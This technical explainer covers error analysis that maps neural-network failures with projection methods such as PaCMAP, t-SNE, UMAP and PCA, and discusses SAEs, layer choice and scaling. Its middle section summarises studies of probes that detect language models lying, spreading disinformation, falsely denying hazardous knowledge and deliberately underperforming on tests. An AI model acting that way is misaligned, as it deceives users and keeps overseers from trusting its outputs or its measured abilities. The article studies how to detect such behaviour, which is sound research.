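# Finding kinds of model failure with PaCMAP and other low-dimensional projections

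## What averages hide about model failures

Error analysis is the study of where and why a machine learning model goes wrong. The models here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. An analyst usually begins by counting a network's failures, such as wrong answers, unsafe answers or lies, but the count doesn't show whether they have one cause or several. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for diagnosing the mistakes of AI agents, is based on the observation that similar bad outcomes can have different causes and that the same error can appear in different tasks. Fixing one cause may do nothing about the others, so it matters which failures share a cause.

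To look for different kinds of failure, an analyst can record the network's internal state during each failure and use an algorithm to plot the failures on a plane. Failures with similar states land near each other, and the analyst looks for separate clumps.

### From activations to a map

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called activations. From here on, a feature is one measured quantity describing the network's internal state on an input. It can be a single activation or a statistic computed from many activations. The original features are the full set for each case, often hundreds or thousands of numbers, before any algorithm reduces them.

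A network's internal features may separate kinds of cases that no one has labelled. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) studies image classifiers that do badly on unlabelled subtypes within a class, and builds on evidence that a network's features often contain information about those subtypes.

Raw activations are hard to read because one activation commonly responds to several unrelated things. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour, widely use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to address this problem. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites activations as a few active units out of many. Researchers were using SAEs on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

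The mechanics fit in two lines. Given a list of activations h, the SAE computes unit values z = f(h) and then tries to rebuild the activations as ĥ = b + Dz, where each column of D is the pattern that one unit contributes and b is a fixed offset. Training looks for the f, D and b that make the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

as small as possible. The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor, the second typically grows with the amount of unit activity, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. In *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), an SAE turns the 2,560 activations at one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B into 16,384 units, most of them at zero on any given input.

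People can often name what activates a sparse autoencoder (SAE) unit, but this doesn't show that the units are an accurate list of what the network computes. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and point out that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which doesn't guarantee that the units recover any specific underlying structure. SAE units also don't necessarily detect failures better than raw activations. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used both, taken from the same layer of the same model, to spot deceptive answers, and the two performed about equally well.

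People can't visualize 16,384 dimensions, so a projection places high-dimensional points in a few dimensions, usually two. The resulting picture is called a map. PaCMAP (Pairwise Controlled Manifold Approximation Projection) draws its map by pulling some pairs of points together and pushing others apart. "Activation Atlas" (2019), a well-known early example of mapping a network's insides, collected activations from a million images, projected them onto a plane, and drew for each patch of the plane the sort of image that would produce the activations there. The atlas revealed confusions that an accuracy figure would not have shown, such as a detector that responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to the teeth and pink mouth of a shark.

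Cases that lie close together on a map, or that a clustering algorithm puts together, form a group. A group is only a candidate for a kind of failure, which is a set of failures that share a cause or mechanism.

### What the usual numbers discard

The most common summary of a model's failures is its error rate, which doesn't show where the errors fall. A model with a 5% error rate might fail on one case in twenty throughout the data, or on half the cases in one tenth of the data and nowhere else. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) found a milder form of the second pattern, with performance differing by up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients. According to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), the usual remedy is to break the results down by recorded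 attributes such as age and sex. This doesn't show how performance varies with attributes that nobody recorded.

An analyst with access to internal features can compare each feature's mean over the failures with its mean over the successes, and treat large differences as clues. But a mean of zero can come from values that are all zero or from values split evenly between +1 and −1, and the means don't show which values occur together. Losing this information can make a detector much worse. Moustafa and colleagues built one detector from only the difference between the mean activations of deceptive and truthful answers, and another by logistic regression, which fits the weights for all activations jointly. On lies in which the model had to convince a user of something false about itself, the logistic detector scored 0.84 at the deeper of two layers and the detector based on means scored 0.44,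 slightly worse than guessing.

Those scores are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the third common summary. The analyst trains a classifier to give failures high scores and successes low ones. *SubROC* (2025) defines the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (here a failure) ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

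AUROC compares every positive with every negative, so comparisons with other subsets can hide a weakness inside one subset. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give an example with six cases. In one subset, the positives score 0.9 and 0.8 and the negative scores 0.4. In the other, the positive scores 0.6 and the negatives score 0.7 and 0.3. Only one of the nine possible pairs is in the wrong order (0.6 against 0.7), so the overall AUROC is 8/9, or 0.889. But that pair is one of only two inside the second subset, so the AUROC there is 0.5, no better than chance. The masking can be worse in larger datasets, because a subset with a tenth of the failures and a tenth of the successes contains only one in a hundred of the pairs.

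### Four groups that no average detects

In all of these cases, a finer breakdown would have revealed the problem, provided the analyst knew how to divide the data. A small constructed example shows how badly that choice can go wrong. Suppose a network has three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which is always +1 or −1. Over 1,200 test cases, it succeeds 800 times and fails 400 times, as follows.

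| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Successes | Failures | x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 100 | 100 | + |
| + | − | − | 100 | 100 | + |
| − | + | − | 100 | 100 | + |
| − | − | + | 100 | 100 | + |
| + | + | − | 100 | 0 | − |
| + | − | + | 100 | 0 | − |
| − | + | + | 100 | 0 | − |
| − | − | − | 100 | 0 | − |

Among the failures, x₁ is +1 in 200 cases and −1 in 200, so its mean is zero. The same is true of x₂ and x₃, and of all three features among the successes, so comparing means shows no difference between failures and successes.

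Covariance, which measures whether two features tend to rise and fall together, doesn't distinguish the failures from the successes either. With means of zero, the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is the average of their product. In the four rows that contain failures, x₁x₂ is +1, −1, −1 and +1, which averages to zero. The other two pairs also give zero, as do all the pairs among the successes. Breaking down the error rate doesn't help, because it is one third overall, among cases with x₁ = +1, and among cases with both x₁ and x₂ at +1.

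Logistic regression does no better on these data. It gives all three features a weight of zero, so every case gets the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. Even someone who chose the weights by hand, knowing the correct labels, could not get an AUROC above about 0.53 from a weighted sum of the three features.

Yet the failures fall into four separate groups. If the eight combinations are the corners of a cube, the failures are at four corners, no two of which share an edge. Each of these corners is 2√2, or about 2.8, from the other three.

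The product of all three features does reveal the pattern. It equals +1 in every failure and averages zero over the successes. The network fails half the time when the product is +1 and never when it is −1. As a score, the product has an AUROC of 0.75, the highest these features allow, because half of the successes lie on the same corners as the failures.

Nobody would think to compute the three-way product, since no single feature or pair of features hints that these three belong together. The only systematic way to find it is to test every triple, and the 16,384 SAE units in the Gemma example form about 733 billion triples. At the usual significance threshold of one in twenty, chance alone would flag about 37 billion of them. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that add products of activations to the usual weighted sum, starting with pairs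 and moving on to triples and larger products. The number of weights grows exponentially with the size of the products, so the classifiers use a compressed form instead of a separate weight for each combination. Stopping at pairs would take less computation, but in the example above the pairs carry no signal either. A hidden pattern could also take a form other than a three-way product.

A projection avoids the search because it compares whole cases across all their features at once, so nobody has to name the important combination in advance. With only three features, the four corners would be easy to see.

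The example contains no irrelevant features, which makes the groups easier to find. If the same three features were mixed with thousands of unrelated ones, the distances between cases would mostly reflect the unrelated ones. The successes also form eight groups, four of which coincide with the groups of failures. An analyst who mapped only the failures would see real groups but have no evidence that they had anything to do with failing. That evidence comes from the four corners where the network only succeeds.

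### A real mixture: deceptive answers

Research on lie detection provides a real example of mixed failures. The failure is a deceptive answer from a language model, and the usual detector is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether one probe can detect every kind of deception.

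Researchers gave Google's Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be dishonest. They recorded the activations at one layer and fitted a logistic regression probe to tell the two conditions apart. They left out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each statement so that the probe could not simply detect whether the finished statement was true. Then they tested the probe on ten datasets of the model's own answers, including lies under pressure, disinformation and deliberate underperformance on tests.

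With a generic pair of instructions, the probe had a mediocre mean AUROC of 0.689, but its scores on individual datasets ranged from 0.984 to 0.374. On the best dataset it hardly ever erred, while on the worst it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Natarajan and colleagues tried to improve the mean in two ways. Choosing the best single probe for all the datasets raised it to 0.721, a gain of 0.032. They also wrote instructions for 16 named kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluff and white lie, trained a probe on each, and took the best of these for each dataset. This raised the mean to 0.797, a gain of 0.108, more than three times the gain from the best single probe.

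The comparison is biased toward the specialised probes. The researchers ran all of them on each dataset and reported the best score, and the highest of many noisy scores will beat the average even if the division into kinds is meaningless. The single probe had no such advantage, because they picked it using small samples held out from three of the ten datasets. Two checks indicate that part of the gain is real. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. On artificial datasets that each contained one known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases, though it ranked among the top three in only 8.

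So there are probably several kinds of failure, but fewer than 16. When Natarajan and colleagues grouped the deception probes by how closely their scores agreed, the probes formed four clusters. One cluster contained the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie, with an average correlation of 0.85. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a later study of deception probes, also interprets the result as showing that different types of deception can have different representations in the model, some of which overlap heavily.

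Moustafa and colleagues found an even wider spread in another model, Mistral Small 3.1. Their logistic probe averaged 0.47 over four datasets and two layers, which looks like guessing. At the deeper layer, though, it scored 0.84 on the lies meant to convince a user and 0.13 when the model falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. A score as low as 0.13 means the probe detected a consistent difference but got its direction wrong. They caution that some of this reversal probably comes from the gap between their training data and the test scenarios, rather than from a difference between kinds of lie.

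Natarajan and colleagues started from a taxonomy of human deception published in 1991. An analyst with a few hundred unexplained failures usually has no such taxonomy and hopes that the groups on a map will provide one. Whether the groups can do so depends on two questions.

A projection can show groups that don't exist in the original features, and some sets of failures may have no groups at all, so any groups in a projection need to be checked against the original data. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) measured how much each part of the input contributed to the wrong output in 57 language model failures, and for 23 of them also analysed detailed graphs of the contributions inside the model. The data showed no cleanly separable clusters along any single structural dimension, though there could still be groups that appear only in combinations of features.

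A group of failures that lie close together in a projection may not be a distinct kind of failure. Cases can lie together because they share a topic or a prompt format, with successes right beside them. Even a feature that reliably distinguishes the failures in a group may play no part in causing them, because a useful predictor need not be a variable that the model uses, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note.

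## Choosing which failures and which features to project

A projection starts from a table with one row per case and one column per feature. The analyst chooses the cases and features, and either choice can create or hide groups before the projection is run.

### Failures alone or with successes

A map of only the failures uses the whole plane to show how they differ from each other. Adding successes can make those differences harder to see. If successes outnumber failures by twenty to one, only about one pair of cases in 440 consists of two failures, so the map mostly shows how the successes differ from each other, with the failures scattered among them.

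Leaving the successes out has a worse drawback, because the analyst then can't tell whether a group has anything to do with failing, as the cube example showed. An analyst can draw one map with the successes and one without, or include only as many successes as failures.

Another option is to pick successes that resemble the failures. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built *ProbeLLM*, a system that writes test questions for a language model, checks the answers and groups the failures. For all but the smallest groups, a second language model then describes what the failures have in common. It is given a few typical failures and some from the group's edge, with each edge case paired with the most similar question that the first model answered correctly. Huang and colleagues argue that the second model needs the correct answers to tell what distinguishes failure from success, and the edge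 cases to avoid describing the failure too broadly. Such pairs are also useful on a map, because when a failure and a success lie side by side, the features may be missing whatever made the difference.

Researchers often produce failures on purpose, and the method they use can itself create groups on the map. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) had models read right and wrong answers supplied with the benchmarks. The activations therefore show how a model represents someone else's error, which may differ from how it makes its own. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, which can name pictures, until it made mistakes. If the groups on a map match the datasets or procedures behind the failures, they probably reflect how the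 failures were produced rather than different kinds of failure.

### Which layer

A model with 32 layers produces 32 sets of activations for every token, plus the token's embedding before the first layer. According to earlier research summarised in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025), the first layers turn tokens into concepts and the last ones refine the output. This is a reason to use the middle layers when mapping failures of knowledge or reasoning.

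Aiersilan's results on hallucinations, which are fluent but unsupported statements, are consistent with this. The study used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, quantized to four bits per weight. Aiersilan trained a probe at every layer to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the three natural-language datasets, the linear probes did best at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, and at layer 19 or 20 of 28 in Qwen. Their AUROCs at those layers ranged from 0.904 to 0.998.

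A separation ratio offers a way to choose a layer without training a probe:

R = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / s

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean activations for right and wrong answers, and s is the average spread of the answers around their own mean. Aiersilan mapped each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset at the layer with the highest ratio. In six of them that was layer 0, the looked-up vectors. The study used only the last token of each answer, so two answers that end in the same token have identical features at layer 0, whatever the question. On these maps the right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, and Aiersilan attributes the high ratios to the identity of the tokens. Aiersilan nevertheless writes in the main text that the ratio follows the probe's performance across all models and datasets, which these six cases contradict.

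A layer that suits a probe can still produce a poor map. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the means of right and wrong answers differ by 4 along a single direction. A probe that found this direction would have an AUROC of 0.998. But two answers from the same class would typically be 90.5 apart, and two from different classes 90.6 apart. A projection that works from these distances would show both classes mixed in one cloud.

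Choosing the layer where a probe best distinguishes right answers from wrong ones also weakens the evidence from the map, because if the two then form separate clouds, the analyst has selected for that outcome. A layer that separates right answers from wrong ones also may not separate one kind of wrong answer from another.

In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) chose a range of layers by computing, at each layer of Gemma 2 9B, the squared distance between an answer's SAE features and the average for truthful answers. Hallucinated answers diverged from truthful ones between layers 23 and 35 of 42. A detector with 100 features from those layers scored 0.93 on the dataset used for training, against 0.81 for the first 13 layers and 0.88 for the last 13. On trivia questions from another dataset, the scores were closer, at 0.80, 0.73 and 0.78. The boundaries of the range may partly reflect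 the length of activation vectors, which Ning and colleagues found grows with depth in GPT-2 and LLaMa. If it also grows in Gemma, squared distances would increase even without any change in how the model represents truth.

Since no criterion is reliable, it makes sense to map several layers. A group that appears at only one of them deserves suspicion.

### Which token

A layer outputs one vector per token, but a map of failures usually needs one per case. The last token's vector is a common choice because it can contain information from the whole answer. But it can also reflect punctuation, formatting, or how the finished text reads. Natarajan and colleagues left out the last five tokens to avoid a similar problem.

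Averaging activations over an answer's tokens makes the result depend less on how the answer ends, but it dilutes local errors. If one wrong year in a 60-token answer changes only one token's activations, that change is divided by 60 in the average.

The first token causes a different problem. Ning and colleagues found that its vector is far longer than the others in the middle layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMa. If it were a hundred times as long, it would outweigh the other 49 tokens in the average of a 50-token text by at least two to one. Many models start every input with the same marker, so each average includes the same large vector divided by the number of tokens. A map of these averages could show a long streak of cases ordered only by length. Ning and colleagues leave the first position out of many of their maps.

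Tokens from one answer resemble each other, so treating every token as its own case adds less data than it seems to. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tried to provoke three types of hallucination in GPT-2, a small early language model, and compared tests on individual tokens with tests on whole prompts. The token-level tests inflated significance by a factor of 4 to 16. On a map, the tokens from each long answer could form their own clump, which a reader could mistake for a kind of failure.

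### Raw activations, SAE units or computed statistics

Raw activations keep everything the layer outputs, but an analyst who finds a group in them can't easily say what its members share. SAE units are easier to name. Deception probes performed about equally well with either, but this may not hold for projections, because they depend on distances between points and SAE units produce unusual distances.

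Chen and colleagues used SAEs with 131,072 units per layer, of which about 30 are active at a time. For simplicity, suppose each case has exactly 30 active units, all with the value 1. Two cases that share k active units then have a squared distance of 60 − 2k. Cases that share none are all about 7.7 apart, however different their content, and sharing ten only reduces this to 6.3. If most pairs share few units, the map will tend to look like a featureless ball.

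Selecting units beforehand can help. Chen and colleagues scored each unit by

Cᵢ = sᵢ dᵢ · (u_wrong − u_correct)

where sᵢ is the unit's activity, dᵢ is the pattern it contributes to the activations, and the two u vectors are the ones the model uses to score the wrong and the correct token. A high value means that the unit directly raises the score of the wrong token relative to the correct one. They kept the 100 units with the largest average scores for their detector.

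Among the top 50, they looked for units whose strongest activations came from hallucinations and found four clear cases. Two are associated with numerical substitution, one with answers that give the year as 1993 and the other with shifted numbers, such as a date four years too late. The other two are associated with entity replacement, one with confusions within a field, such as Edison for Tesla, and the other with swaps of celebrities, such as Rowling for Tolkien. For three of the four units, all ten of the strongest activations came from hallucinations, and nine of the ten did for the fourth.

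These units show that an SAE can represent different errors separately, but they are weak evidence that the model has two natural kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues built their dataset from equal numbers of numerical and entity errors, so the division was already in the data. The score also favours units that promote a particular wrong token. A unit that promotes "1993" will naturally accompany answers containing 1993, but this doesn't explain why the model got the year wrong. The study didn't switch the units off to see whether the errors stopped. Because the study selected units that favour wrong answers, a map of those units would tend to separate failures from successes.

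Statistics computed from the network are fewer and have known meanings, whether they summarise a graph of contributions inside the model or its final output. Yang and colleagues used six numbers that describe how the damaged model distributed probability over about 32,000 possible tokens. One of them, flatness, rose from 0.27 for correct names to 0.83 for invented words. Flatness alone barely distinguishes errors related to the target in meaning, which averaged 0.385, from errors related in both meaning and sound, which averaged 0.388. Yang and colleagues describe the ordering as continuous, so a map of such features may show a single streak from mild to severe confusion, which an analyst shouldn't cut into groups.

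Computed statistics can also duplicate each other. Yang and colleagues include both entropy, H, and the divergence from a uniform distribution over V tokens, which by the usual definition equals log V − H. If they used that definition, the two features carry the same information, which then counts twice in every distance.

### When only text is available

Developers of closed models don't release activations, so an analyst may have to work with text embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a passage. Huang and colleagues point out that embeddings of the prompt alone tend to group cases by topic. Two chemistry questions will lie close together even if the model misread one and miscalculated in the other, and a chemistry question will lie far from a history question even if the model overlooked the word "not" in both.

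ProbeLLM therefore uses a language model to compare the wrong answer with the correct one and describe the mismatch, then embeds this description together with the question. Topic still affects the features because the question is part of the embedded text. One of the groups for GPT-5.2, for example, centres on hyperfine splitting in a type of spectroscopy, which is a subject rather than a kind of error. The features also depend on how another model describes the error.

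*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) compared two sources of features, a text embedding of each task and a record of which of 18 models passed or failed it. The comparison covered 1,253 tasks from six benchmarks, and at least one leading model had failed each task. A clustering algorithm grouped the tasks and left out isolated ones.

| Features | Groups | Groups that span benchmarks | Tasks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
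| Text only | 15 | 40.0% | 45.2% |
| Text weighted 0.7, record 0.3 | 8 | 25.0% | 16.4% |
| Text weighted 0.1, record 0.9 | 25 | 86.7% | 3.0% |
| Record only | 16 | 81.2% | 20.3% |

The results support the complaint that text groups cases by subject, although tasks that the same models fail may simply be equally hard. The third row also shows how much small choices can change the groups. Because the weights are squared, text contributes only 1/82 of the squared distance between cases that are equally far apart in text and in record, yet adding it raised the number of groups from 16 to 25. Saban reports choosing the weight by silhouette score, which compares each case's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. But the chosen mixture scored 0.119, below the 0.21 for the record alone and the 0.28 for a mixture with more text.

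Twelve of the models had no results on three of the benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with that model's average rather than −1, which would have made missing results look like extreme failures. However, this gives all tasks from those three benchmarks the same twelve values, which draws them closer together.

### Scaling and distance

The usual Euclidean distance sums squared differences, d² = Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², so a feature with ten times the range of another contributes about a hundred times as much. The six statistics in Yang and colleagues' study have very different ranges. Flatness lies between 0 and 1, while another statistic is the effective number of candidate tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 32,000. Without scaling, this count could dominate the map, and the cases would line up by that one number. The standard fix is to subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation.

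Standardising works badly for features that are almost always zero. If an SAE unit takes the value 1 in two of 400 cases and 0 in the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.07, so standardising puts those two cases about 14 standard deviations from all the others on that feature. For a unit that is active in half the cases, the gap between active and inactive cases is only 2. The map may then show tiny, remote groups whose members share one rare unit and little else.

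Another choice is whether vector length should count. Cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, compares only directions. Scaling every vector to length 1 has the same effect, because the squared Euclidean distance then equals 2(1 − cos θ). Ning and colleagues scaled their vectors this way before mapping activations from many layers, because the longer vectors in later layers would otherwise have hidden everything else.

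Kinds of failure can differ in the length of their vectors, which cosine distance ignores. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) defines three types of hallucination by where a token's vector lies relative to clusters of vocabulary. In center-drift, weak context leads the model towards generic words. In wrong-well convergence, the model commits to the wrong region of meaning, and in a coverage gap, the prompt matches no region. When Korun provoked all three in GPT-2, the length of the looked-up token vectors distinguished coverage gaps from the other two types in 18 of 20 runs.

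### Outliers

Cosine distance also doesn't protect a map from outliers. Ning and colleagues used UMAP, another projection method, with cosine distance to project outputs from the middle layers of LLaMa. In three of six example maps, a few remote points stretched the plotting area and squeezed the rest of the data together, severely in one case.

To find the cause, they examined 15 of the 64 text passages behind one map and found outliers in two. In one passage, a single vector out of 90,068 was an outlier, the one for the full stop after "Russian Pancakes". The other passage had 137 outliers, nearly all from vertical bars used as formatting. Vector length couldn't explain the outliers, because cosine distance ignores it and none of the vectors was too short to have a meaningful direction. The full stop and a vertical bar lay almost on top of each other on the map, but their cosine similarity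 was only about 0.08, so they had little in common except being unlike everything else.

A day of adjusting UMAP's settings didn't remove the extreme outliers. Fitting the map to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 made the problem worse, and nearly every map then had them. An analyst who sees one dense clump and a few distant points should zoom in on the clump and look up the distant points before interpreting either. Deleting those points without reading them is risky, because they could be a rare kind of failure.

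### Whitening and the three hallucination types

Whitening goes further than standardising, because it also removes correlations between features. It begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. (PaCMAP can run a PCA step of its own.) For activations h with mean μ, whitening computes

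wᵢ = vᵢ · (h − μ) / √(λᵢ + ε)

where vᵢ is the i-th direction, λᵢ is the variance along it, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. Afterwards every direction has a variance of about 1.

Whitening can change distances drastically. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026) found that the first 16 directions held 98% of the variance in GPT-2's last layer. Whitening kept 256 directions and gave them equal weight, which cut the share of those 16 to about 6%. This can reveal a difference that a few dominant directions had hidden, but it can also magnify noise. If an analyst whitens 300 failures, each with 4,096 activations, using all 299 directions in which they vary, every failure ends up exactly the same distance from every other, and any groups disappear. Korun avoided this by computing the transformation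 from about 2,400 vectors of separate text.

Before whitening, center-drift and wrong-well hallucinations had not separated reliably, differing in at most 3 of 20 runs. The later study used 30 prompts per type, repeated the text generation 20 times, and measured how closely each whitened vector matched the nearest of 40 clusters. Wrong-well cases were expected to match best and coverage gaps worst, and the averages followed that order, at 0.180 for wrong-well, 0.172 for center-drift and 0.168 for coverage gaps. After correction for multiple comparisons, wrong-well cases differed from coverage gaps in 8 of the 20 runs but from center-drift cases in only 3, and Korun treats the latter pair as unresolved.

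The difference between wrong-well cases and coverage gaps is worth taking seriously because it was in the direction expected from the definitions of the types in all 20 runs, and the whitening did not use the type labels. But the effect is small. Korun's effect size of 0.31 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, so the two types would overlap heavily on a map.

With 15 prompts per type, an entropy-based measure on the whitened data had looked like the study's strongest result, distinguishing the types in 90% of runs. With 30 prompts per type, it did so in only 5%. Repeating the runs had not exposed the problem because every run used the same prompts. The cluster-match result also relies on repeated runs, and Korun chose cluster match as the main measure after trying several measures and ways of processing the data. The result held up with 30 prompts per type, but half of those were the original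 ones, and it has not been tested on an entirely new set. For now, the separation is better treated as a hypothesis suggested by the whitened data than as a finding about how GPT-2 fails.

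## How PaCMAP draws a map, compared with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

A projection places every case from the table of cases and features on a plane, which can't preserve all the distances between them. In the cube example, each of the four groups of failures is about 2.8 from the other three. At most three points on a plane can be equally far from each other, so any map of these groups gets some of the distances wrong. Projection methods differ mainly in which distances they are designed to preserve.

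*Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examines why t-SNE and UMAP succeed or fail, then introduces PaCMAP. PaCMAP borrows from both and also uses PCA, the oldest of the four methods.

### PCA keeps the largest variation

A PCA map uses only the first two PCA directions, v₁ and v₂, along which the cases vary most. If μ is the mean of all cases, a case with features x goes to the position

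y = ( v₁ · (x − μ), v₂ · (x − μ) )

PCA is like viewing a cloud of points from the angle at which it looks widest. Two cases are never further apart on a PCA map than in the features it was made from, so a gap on the map is also a gap in those features. But groups that are separate in the features can overlap on the map if the gap between them lies along the line of sight. In the cube example, the failures vary equally in every direction, so every plane captures the same amount of variation and PCA could return any of them. Some planes show all four groups, but a plane at right angles to the line joining two groups puts those two on top of each other, so the map shows only three.

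PCA sometimes succeeds where methods based on distances fail. In the previous section's example with 4,096 activations, distances were almost useless because the means of right and wrong answers differed along only one direction. But if the two classes are equally common, the variance along that direction is 5, compared with 1 along every other. PCA would find the direction and show two clouds if it had 10,000 cases, but with a few hundred, random variation in the other directions would largely hide it.

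### t-SNE and UMAP keep neighbours together

t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, and UMAP for Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection. Both are designed to keep each case close to its nearest neighbours, without using most of the other distances. This lets them flatten curved shapes that PCA can only show from one side.

t-SNE first turns distances between the original features into probabilities. For each case i, it computes

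p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

which is high for cases close to i and nearly zero for distant ones. The width σᵢ differs from case to case. The analyst chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each case should have, and t-SNE adjusts every σᵢ to match it. A case with ten equally close neighbours, and all other cases too far away to matter, has a perplexity of 10. Averaging the two directions gives one affinity per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2N, where N is the number of cases.

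On the map, t-SNE measures affinity with a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Z

where Z is the sum of the same expression over all pairs. It then moves the points, usually from random starting positions, to make

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

as small as possible. Because each term is multiplied by pᵢⱼ, errors about neighbours cost the most. If pᵢⱼ is 0.01 and the map shows a tenth of that affinity, the pair adds 0.023 to the total. The same tenfold error adds only 0.00023 when pᵢⱼ is 0.0001. Placing two unrelated cases side by side costs almost nothing directly, although it lowers the affinities of all other pairs because the q values must add up to 1.

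The map formula falls off much more slowly with distance than the bell curve used for the original features. Before division by the totals, a bell curve of width 1 drops to 1% of its peak at a distance of 3.0, while the map formula does so at 9.9. Moderately similar cases can therefore sit well apart on the map, which leaves room around each point for its closest neighbours.

UMAP starts from a list of each case's k nearest neighbours and weights them by

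w = exp(−max(0, distance − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from case i to its nearest neighbour. UMAP sets σᵢ so that a case's weights add up to log₂ k, which is 4 for 16 neighbours. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, so even an isolated failure has a full-strength link to some other case. If two cases give each other different weights a and b, UMAP uses a + b − ab, so weights of 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.6.

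UMAP then repeatedly pulls neighbours together, in proportion to their weights, and pushes each case away from randomly chosen non-neighbours. It treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no probability (Kim and Wang, 2024, *Inductive Global and Local Manifold Approximation and Projection*), so it avoids t-SNE's sums over the whole dataset and runs faster.

t-SNE and UMAP make little use of the distance between groups that share no neighbours. Repulsion also fades with distance on the map, so once two groups are well apart, they barely move, and their final positions depend largely on where they started. Wang and colleagues tested this with a simple curve that was already two-dimensional. Both methods struggled to keep its overall shape from ordinary starting positions. They kept it when they started from the correct shape enlarged 1,000 times, but only because the points were too far apart to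 move each other.

### The three kinds of pairs in PaCMAP

PaCMAP is meant to preserve both neighbours and the overall arrangement. It does this with three lists of pairs. By default, each case contributes ten neighbour pairs, five mid-near pairs and twenty further pairs.

For the neighbour pairs, PaCMAP takes the 60 nearest cases by ordinary distance and keeps the ten with the smallest scaled distance:

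‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (σᵢσⱼ)

In this formula, σᵢ is the average distance from case i to its fourth, fifth and sixth nearest neighbours. Suppose a failure in a sparse region has σ = 4. One candidate neighbour is 5 away in an equally sparse region, so its scaled distance is 25/16, or about 1.6. Another is 4.5 away but in a dense region with σ = 1, so its scaled distance is 20.25/4, or about 5.1. PaCMAP ranks the first candidate ahead of the second, which makes it less likely to attach a loose group to a dense one nearby.

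All ten neighbours then count equally. This matters for rare failures, because each member of a group of six has only five possible neighbours within the group. Its other five neighbour pairs must connect it to points outside the group, and they pull just as hard.

To form a mid-near pair for a case, PaCMAP picks six other cases at random and pairs it with the second closest. On average, that second case is closer than about 71% of the dataset, so it is usually neither a neighbour nor among the most distant cases. If a group contains a quarter of all cases, and its members are closer to each other than to anything else, about 47% of their mid-near pairs stay inside the group. For a group with 5% of the cases, only about 3% of the pairs do. The pairs that leave a group tend to link it to the groups it most resembles, giving PaCMAP information about the overall arrangement that t-SNE and UMAP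 lack.

Further pairs link a case to random cases outside its list of neighbours, and some of those cases belong to its own group. In a dataset of 400 cases, a case in a group of 100 has only ten listed neighbours there, so about 23% of its further pairs lie inside the group and spread the group out.

With 400 failures, the three lists contain 14,000 entries, some of them duplicates. There are 79,800 possible pairs, so the two points in most pairs exert no direct force on each other.

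### The loss and the forces

The loss is the quantity that PaCMAP tries to make small by moving the points:

w_N Σ d/(10 + d) + w_M Σ d/(10,000 + d) + w_F Σ 1/(1 + d)

The first sum runs over the neighbour pairs, the second over the mid-near pairs and the third over the further pairs. The weights w_N, w_M and w_F change as the map develops.

Wang and colleagues define d as the squared distance between two points on the map, plus 1. If r is the ordinary distance, then d = r² + 1. Points that coincide therefore have d = 1, and points with d = 10 are 3 apart, not 10.

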